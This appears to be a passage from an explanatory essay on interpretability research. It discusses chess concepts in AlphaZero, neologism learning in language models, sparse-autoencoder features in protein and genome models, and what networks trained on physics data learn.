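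Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss a weaker conjecture, that people could understand a network's concepts if someone explained them well, even if nobody has those concepts now. They call concepts that people could never understand "alien". If alien concepts are few or unimportant, interpretability can succeed without convergence. They leave the proof of the weaker conjecture to others, but experiments with a chess engine bear on both conjectures.

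### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is an intermediate case. People invented chess, but AlphaZero learned it without seeing a human game, by starting with random weights and playing against itself. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A separate search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. The network then learns to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games.

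McGrath and colleagues tested whether the network had nonetheless acquired human chess concepts. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. One such rule gives 1 if the player to move has two bishops on squares of opposite colours, and 0 otherwise. Many of the rules came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for features such as king safety and mobility. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as pins and forks.

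They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and trained linear probes to predict each concept from the network's activations. They did this at every layer and at many points during a million steps of training, so they could see when a concept appeared and where. A penalty on the probe's weights limited it to a small share of the 16,384 activations in a layer. This made it less likely that the probe would work out the concept by itself. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

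r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw position and on random numbers in place of a concept.

The probes predicted many concepts better from the activations than from the raw position. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was hard to predict early in training, but after 64,000 steps the probes reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Predictions of many other concepts began to improve around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results.

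Concepts also differed in where the probes detected them best. The probes got better with each layer at detecting the opponent's checkmate threats, which suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. For threats in general and for the balance of pieces, the probes did best at an early layer and much worse later. The network may use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

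The probes barely detected some concepts. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and many of the others also involved pawns. This may be due more to the probes than to AlphaZero, since a board can have many pawns and the penalty discourages a probe from using many activations.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation made its largest errors. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account, and the probe's errors thus reflect a difference between the engines.

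These results are evidence against the idea that networks learn human concepts only from human data. The agreement more likely comes from the game itself, since anyone who plays well needs to know whether the queen is in danger. But chess has simple rules that people made up, so the agreement may not carry over to tasks that people didn't design.

As with any probe, one trained to predict a concept such as king safety might score highly by detecting something that merely accompanies it. No value of r² definitely shows that a concept is present, either. Interventions are difficult because chess concepts depend on each other. If a queen stands between its king and an attacking rook, moving the queen away to save it from capture would put the king in check, so an experimenter can't remove the threat to the queen this way without also changing whether the king is in check. Changing the activations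 instead might put the network in a state that never occurs in play.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already written down. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They were inspired by a famous move that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

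They began with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the other, so whatever separated the two was probably something AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, the search provides a preferred line of play and some worse ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a worse line. Schut and colleagues looked for a sparse vector v such that

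v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

For example, suppose the activations are (2, 1) and then (3, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) along the worse line. The vector (1, 0) meets both conditions using only one neuron. The researchers reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

A layer has so many activations, and one position imposes so few conditions, that some vector will almost always fit. Most of these vectors either mean nothing beyond that position or match ideas people already know. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

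The first was *teachability*. For each vector, they found other positions that met the same conditions and trained a "student" on some of them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of those positions. A concept was teachable if the student then chose better moves in the positions it hadn't trained on. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain didn't come merely from copying a stronger player. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

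The second filter was *novelty*. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and collected the main directions in which the activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of each kind:

novelty = (error using k directions from human games) − (error using k directions from AlphaZero's games).

They kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of a thousand candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. A high novelty score means that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a grandmaster might still know the idea and rarely get to play it.

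Four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each grandmaster attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
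|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

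The result is encouraging, but the study was very small, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, for example, that the answer is often a quiet, unnatural-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas anyway. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did, would have helped to show whether this happened.

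The teaching tests show that the positions have something learnable in common, but not that the vector caused AlphaZero to choose its moves. Schut's later thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), treats checking that a concept influences behaviour as a separate step, done before translating the concept for people.

### Moves without a stored reason

Lewis Smith, who also doubts that a list of features can describe a whole network, uses AlphaZero to show that there may be no concept to extract. Much of AlphaZero's strength comes from its search. Suppose the network on its own rates the position after move A at 0.50 and the position after move B at 0.55. The search then looks further and finds that A leaves AlphaZero with at least 0.60 against any reply, while one reply to B leaves it with 0.30. AlphaZero plays A. The system records somewhere that A won the comparison,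 but no part of the network needs to contain a reason for preferring A. The reason is spread over all the positions the search examined, of which there may be thousands.

Schut and colleagues' method partly answers this objection, because it uses activations from the lines the search explored. If good continuations have something in common, such as more room for White's pieces, the method can find it. If move A works only because of a coincidence deep in the search, the best explanation is the sequence of moves. A chess player would accept that as an explanation of one move, but it wouldn't help with the next position.

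Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that explaining a model may not be enough to explain a system that does a lot of computation around it. This objection applies to any system that calls a network many times before acting. It is weaker for newer chess networks that play at grandmaster level without explicit search, because whatever determines their moves has to be inside the network.

### New words for machine concepts

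Schut and colleagues could only roughly describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle, as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims. Many ordinary chess plans fit that description. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people should coin new words for concepts like this one.

They compare this to how chess players came to talk about pins and forks. A good word is general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be too specific to use often, and "thing" is too general to be informative. Tracing every step of a network's computation has the first problem, and only testing its outputs has the second. People could also combine new words with the rest of the language, for example to ask a model for an answer that has one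 newly named quality but not another.

A new word can also help prevent wishful thinking. Researchers found a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the concept may differ from what they mean by sentiment.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that a long description in ordinary words may do just as well, but they compare relying on one to having to describe a house every time we wanted to mention it. They also reject the idea that people and machines will converge, because superhuman systems will know things that we don't. This doesn't quite follow, because a machine can also outperform people through sheer computing power or by reasoning better with familiar concepts, as Schut and colleagues point out.

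Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained such words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added one new word to a small version of Google's Gemma 3. To each of a set of questions they added a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and they paired the questions with answers that had a chosen quality, such as being short. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, to make those answers more likely.

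They measured success by how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers the word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score).

The usual answers averaged 787 words and the short training answers 90. The new word closed 105% of this gap, so answers shrank to about 55 words. Across seven qualities, including flattery and deliberate wrongness, the average share of the gap closed was 92%, and the lowest was 36%, for long answers.

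The experimenters then asked the model what its new words meant, and tested each description by putting it into the request in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, although the model had never seen a definition, so a model's account of its own concepts can be useful. But it needs checking, because for a word that made the model use "like" more often, the description closed only 32% of the gap, while the word itself closed 103%.

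In one especially odd reply, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned to associate with one-sentence answers. When the experimenters asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. English speakers don't use "lack" this way, so even a model that learned from human text can give an ordinary word a meaning that people wouldn't guess.

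So far, these experiments have mostly taught human concepts to a model. The closest they came to a machine concept was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability. Nobody has yet trained a word for a concept like AlphaZero's and shown that it helps people understand the concept.

### Salience without a human concept

A concept's salience doesn't depend on whether any person has the concept. If the concept behind the bishop puzzle guides AlphaZero's play, it was already salient before the grandmasters studied it. Researchers can also measure salience without having a name for the concept. If they have a vector for it, they can change the activation along that vector and count how many moves change.

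We learn little about the salience of human concepts by finding them inside a network. McGrath and colleagues' probes measured how well AlphaZero's activations predict human concepts, not how much of AlphaZero's play those concepts explain. A network could contain every concept in the chess books and still use others to choose its best moves. In a separate analysis, they came closer to measuring salience by using human concepts to predict the network's estimate of the result. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on which side's pieces were worth more in total. King safety and mobility became important only later.

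Versatility depends more on people, since they choose the questions. Questions about king safety and the value of the pieces will favour concepts that chess players already have. A new concept might score badly because nobody has thought to ask the questions it would help answer. Researchers could correct for this by basing some questions on the model's behaviour, such as why two versions of AlphaZero choose different moves in the same position.

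Researchers can also look for missing concepts in the cases that familiar ones fail to explain. Anything those cases have in common is a candidate for a new unit. In the 12 positions, the common factor was a queen in danger, an idea that every chess player knows, but the same search could lead to one that nobody has named.

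## Models of proteins, genomes and physical systems

Unlike chess, proteins and planetary orbits are not human inventions. People collect data about them but don't shape what the data contain, so there is less reason to expect a network to predict them using concepts people already have.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A *protein language model* treats each amino acid as a token and learns to fill in hidden ones. This is a task, so we can still ask how much of the model's behaviour a concept accounts for. But biologists usually want to know something else, such as where a protein binds a metal or why one version of it survives heating. For example, the concept "start of the chain" helps a model predict the first token, because most protein chains start with the amino acid methionine, but it explains nothing about what a protein does.

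Researchers therefore have to judge salience in other ways. They can start from a scientific question and look, for example, for features associated with heat resistance. They can also change a feature inside the model and see whether its predictions change, or alter the protein itself in a laboratory. These two experiments test different claims. If switching off a feature changes the predictions, the model uses that feature, though it might reflect a quirk in how people collected the data. Replacing an amino acid can show that it affects the protein's stability, but not whether the model used it to predict that stability.

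### Comparing protein features with known biology

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model. This version has six layers, each with an activation of 320 numbers, and they trained a separate dictionary of 10,240 features for each layer. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record what is known about each part of a protein.

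The usual way of scoring such matches would have been unfair to narrow features. One feature is active on two particular amino acids in a section of certain enzymes that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fires anywhere else, but it covers only 1.1% of the amino acids with the label. Simon and Zou therefore counted whole sections, or *domains*, when measuring recall:

precision = correctly flagged amino acids / all flagged amino acids,

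recall = domains with at least one correct flag / all domains with the label.

The narrow feature now scores 1 on both. A feature matched a concept if its F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was above 0.5. This is a fairly low bar, since a feature with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.4 gets 0.57 and counts as a match even though most of its flags are wrong.

| Best result in any layer | Neurons | Dictionary features |
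|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matches with Swiss-Prot | 46 | 2,548 |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

Simon and Zou take this as strong evidence that ESM-2 stores concepts in superposition. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the dictionary has 32 times as many units as there are neurons. As a share of all units, the matches come to about 14% for neurons and 25% for features. The comparison also has the flaw that Arora and colleagues found in earlier studies of language models, because its "neurons" are coordinates of the activations that pass between layers. A fairer comparison would use the neurons inside the MLP blocks.

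The control experiment is more convincing. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new dictionaries, hundreds of features still responded to individual types of amino acid, but none matched the more complex biological concepts. Heap and colleagues had found that automatic labelling scores are nearly the same for trained and random language models, but matching features against a database compiled for other purposes clearly distinguished Simon and Zou's trained model from the shuffled one.

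Larger models seem to contain more known biology. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes dictionaries of 20,480 features for two sizes of ESM-2. The features matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts in the three-billion-parameter version and either 72 or 95 in the smallest, depending on the dictionary's design. The count therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Simon and Zou had matched 143 concepts in the same small model, using a different kind of dictionary and a slightly different list of concepts.

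Like dictionary features, attention heads can line up with biology. Each head is a part of an attention block that links some tokens to others. *From conservation scores to language models* (2026) reports that up to 63% of the strong links in protein models join amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review cautions that this doesn't prove the model relies on the protein's shape.

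### What annotations cannot reward

A score based on Swiss-Prot rewards a dictionary for finding what biologists already know. Suppose a model uses ten patterns, and biologists have named six of them. A dictionary with features for just those six gets a perfect score, while one with features for all ten scores lower because four of its features match no named pattern. Biologists' catalogues can have large gaps. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* points out that by 2025, a leading database of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries.

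Overall, fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's features matched a Swiss-Prot label. Simon and Zou asked the language model Claude to describe a sample of 1,200 features, including unmatched ones, and then to predict from each description how strongly new proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. But Claude also saw database information about the new proteins, so a description that named only the right protein family could predict activity well without identifying what the feature responds to within those proteins.

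Automatic labelling is now done on a much larger scale. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features from a six-billion-parameter protein model. GPT-5 agents described every feature and assigned, for example, 2,984 to binding sites and 1,189 to catalysis. However, an agent asked for a description will usually produce one, so complete coverage doesn't show that every feature has a meaning.

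*ProtSAE* (2025) instead uses annotations while training the dictionary. This can give cleaner features for known concepts. But any match between those features and the annotations is partly a result of the training, so it is weaker evidence that the model already represented the concepts.

Features can reveal missing labels in a protein database. One of Simon and Zou's features responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a pattern shared by a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label. A second database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif in the exception, which indicated that the label was missing from the first database. This is a success, but the motif was already known, and the confirmation came from another database rather than a laboratory. Another feature points to possible binding sites in bacterial enzymes for which Swiss-Prot records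 none, but these still need testing.

Simon and Zou also tested how changing some features affects the model. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features respond to this pattern. Strengthening one of these features on a single glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Changing features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position of the change. The labels "glycine" and "glycine at every third position" therefore describe a difference in what the features do, though this pattern is one of the simplest in biology.

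*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes investigating features that help to predict some property of proteins but have no known function, on the hypothesis that they play a part in an unknown mechanism. A scientist's question can narrow the search for such features. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes a model trained further to predict the temperature at which a nanobody, a small antibody, loses its shape. The features associated with high temperatures covered known causes of stability, such as chemical bonds that tie parts of the chain together, but also some amino acids that nobody had linked to stability before. Experts still had to work out by hand what each feature meant.

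### Genomes and a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Evo 2 is a language model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) reports that features from Evo 2's dictionary correlate with exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep when they make a protein, and introns, the parts they cut out. The best-known feature responds to prophages, viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome.

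*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, independently tested this feature. The feature's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained to find prophages from Evo 2's activations. That is impressive for a feature that nobody trained to find prophages, but its performance varied a lot between genomes. In some, the feature was active only in the prophages, while in others it was noisy or responded to something else. Examples from the first group alone would have made the label look much more reliable than it is.

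Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page reports state-of-the-art predictions of which genetic variants are harmful, tested on 839,000 variants. It also reports interpretable predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their links to disease. The accuracy shows that the model's activations contain information about disease, but it doesn't establish that the reason given for each prediction reflects the model's computation.

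Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) gives the clearest account of a medical finding drawn from a model's internals. Blood contains short fragments of DNA from cells around the body. Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model from Prima Mente, represents these fragments along with their methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on the DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had it.

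Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to depend on it. Probes could recover both methylation and fragment length from the model's activations. To find out which mattered, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated each feature's influence on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

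Goodfire then tested this idea without the big model. It computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome. It kept the 11 most consistently useful of these 2,478 measurements and fitted a simple classifier to them. The table shows results for a separate group of 25 people. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing scores 0.5 on average.

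| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). That claim is premature given a sample of only 25 people. The interval for fragment length almost reaches 0.5 and overlaps heavily with the one for methylation. Goodfire acknowledges that the sample is small and that fragment length might correlate with something other than the disease, such as an artefact of data collection.

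If the finding holds up, it reveals a new use for an old concept. Scientists already measured fragment length and had linked it to cancer. The dictionary showed that length was salient for this diagnosis, which the probes alone could not do. But its features were not the best units for the final explanation. The activations for fragments of different lengths lie along one smooth curve, so the nine features are probably pieces of a single quantity, which the simple classifier used directly.

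### Many features that serve equally well

Cosmologists train networks to estimate properties of the universe, such as how much matter it contains, from maps of simulated universes. The amount of matter affects both the dense clumps in a map and the nearly empty regions between them, so a network could get a good estimate from either. Two networks might be equally accurate while relying on different parts of the map.

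Scientists may want to learn from a network's features and not just use its outputs. Yao and Hagar (2023), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, distinguish mathematical, diagnostic and real-world features. For a cosmological map, these might be a statistic of the whole map, a region that helps to tell one simulated universe from another, and a physical object such as a cluster of galaxies. All three could account for the same estimates. Yao and Hagar conclude that scientists have to choose which features to adopt, because the network doesn't determine this.

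The problem of multiple explanations has a practical consequence here, because a cosmologist who used one network's features as a guide to what matters in the universe might have reached a different view by training another network.

Limiting a network to a few numbers reduces the choice of units. In *Explaining the density profiles of dark matter halos with neural networks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, a network had to summarise each halo, a huge clump of dark matter, in this way. A single number described how the density changes in the outskirts. That number was related to how much mass the halo had gained recently, although the training data contained nothing about the halo's history. When there is only one number, the alternatives differ only in scale, but with two, researchers could again rotate the axes, as with colour and shape.

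In *‘Deep learning’ provides insights into cosmological structure formation*, another study from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, a neural network's predictions indicated that differences between directions in the early universe play no relevant role in how massive a halo becomes. Cosmologists had thought for decades that these differences helped to determine a halo's mass. Because a network might miss information that is there, the researchers first checked on a simpler problem that it could extract the kind of features they were interested in.

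### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Planetary motion is a useful test because we know the right answer, or at least two good ones. Kepler described orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an r² above 0.9999.

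They trained the network further on 100 small datasets and studied what it learned, rather than looking inside it. In each dataset, the network had to predict a different combination of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A network that already used these quantities should learn such tasks easily and treat similar physical situations alike. This one often gave different answers for similar situations and similar answers for different ones. The test comes close to measuring versatility, since it checks whether the same internal quantities help with many new tasks.

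They also trained the network to predict the force on a planet, and then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. When they gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

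The experiment shows that the network had no single rule for gravity that it could apply everywhere. Vafa and colleagues think it relied on separate rules of thumb for different cases. The strange formulas don't mean that the network computes cosines of cosines, because a search for a formula will return one even if the predictions follow no simple law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token embeddings with an r² of about 0.86, which is too inaccurate to calculate distances.

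Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

| Past positions visible | r² for forces | r² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law. If r₀ is the previous position, r₁ the current one and a the acceleration due to gravity, then over a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

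r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)².

If a planet was at (0.98, −0.199) one time step ago and is now at (1, 0), with the sun at the origin, then without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.02, 0.199). In Liu and colleagues' units, the acceleration here is (−1, 0) and the time step is 0.2, so gravity changes the x-coordinate by −0.04 and the planet moves to (0.98, 0.199), which is on a circular orbit. A network given only two past positions has to compute something like this, whereas one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

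So whether forces or ellipses are the better units for explaining a network depends on how much of the past the network receives as input, though both kinds of network predict the same orbits. The evidence comes from probes, not interventions, and from a simpler problem than the original, with one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass.

The networks that were given more positions also made better predictions over long periods, because fitting an ellipse averages out the noise. Kepler's concepts would therefore be the better choice if only prediction mattered. We prefer Newton's because forces also explain tides and falling apples, but nothing in the task of predicting orbits could have led the network to favour them for that reason.

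Liu and colleagues could probe for forces only because Newton had described them more than three centuries earlier.

### Structures that do the work of a concept

The philosopher Florian Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, calls what such networks develop *functional concept proxies*. He defines a proxy relative to a set of tasks. It is something in the network that plays the same causal role as a concept would in a person's reasoning on all of those tasks, but not on at least one task outside the set.

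In one of Boge's examples, physicists had trained a network to recognise collisions that produced a certain new particle. They wanted to know whether it relied on the particle's mass, which they had not given it directly, so they reweighted the data to remove the information about mass. If 500 collisions fall in one range of masses and 50 in another, each collision in the first range gets a weight of 1/500 and each in the second 1/50. Both ranges then count equally, and mass no longer helps to identify the particle. In the simpler of two simulations, the network's performance fell to chance. In the other, the physicists also had to remove information about the angles at which particles scattered.

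Boge argues that the network had a proxy for mass rather than the concept, because nothing in it connected mass with particles or decay. The difference is clearer in an image generator, where switching off certain neurons removed trees from the pictures. Those neurons therefore functioned as a concept of trees, but others produced greyish-violet smudges, which the network treated as just as normal a part of a bedroom as the bed.

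The proxies in these examples stand for things that people understand. Boge is more worried about proxies for things that people don't understand. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious cues from its trainer, and researchers use the name for networks that succeed by exploiting accidents in their data. In the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", a network succeeds because it has found a real, general pattern for which no person has a concept. Scientists then get better predictions but understand no more than before. Boge quotes a member of the team behind Foldit, a protein-folding game, who made this complaint about the structure-predicting program AlphaFold.

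The definition leaves open whether a proxy is a neuron, a direction or something more spread out. Boge allows that we might have reason to believe a proxy exists without being able to locate it. But the idea that a proxy works only for certain tasks helps in judging labels. Evo 2's feature stands in for the concept "prophage" in some genomes but not others, so its label should come with a statement of where researchers have tested it.

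### A missing vocabulary and nobody to check it

Some people conclude that dictionaries matter more for scientific models than for language models. Goodfire notes that a genome model's inputs and internal representations are both harder to read than a text model's. The argument that dictionaries are best for finding unexpected concepts is then stronger, because researchers often have no familiar concepts to test instead.

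The opposite conclusion is that dictionaries deserve less trust here, because no one can read a protein sequence the way they read a sentence. Anyone who reads English can see that the label "stop" wrongly covers "bus stop", but no one can tell just by looking at an amino acid sequence that it has nothing to do with binding zinc. When one language model writes the labels and another checks them, both depend on the same published biology, so they are likely to share its gaps and mistakes.

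The number of features makes this worse. If each of the 16,384 features in a dictionary had a 1% chance of correlating with a disease by accident, about 164 would. In a study of 81 people, some of those correlations could look strong.

Present evidence favours outside tests. The successes so far mostly involve concepts that scientists already had, such as the Nudix box and fragment length. The new binding sites and the unexplained amino acids in nanobodies are still unconfirmed candidates. Dictionaries are a reasonable way to find such candidates, but confirming them is harder than finding them.

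Biology has one advantage over language, because a laboratory can measure whether a protein binds zinc, while no instrument can measure whether a passage is really about manipulation. Such experiments are slow, so quicker checks should come first, such as comparing the dictionary with one from a network with shuffled weights, or trying a feature on genomes from unfamiliar species. The nanobody features would be good candidates for laboratory tests. A laboratory could replace one of the unexplained amino acids and measure whether the nanobody loses its shape at a lower temperature. Researchers could also switch off the corresponding feature and see whether the model predicts a lower temperature for the original nanobody. If both happened, that would be evidence that the amino acid helps the nanobody keep its shape and that the model uses it.
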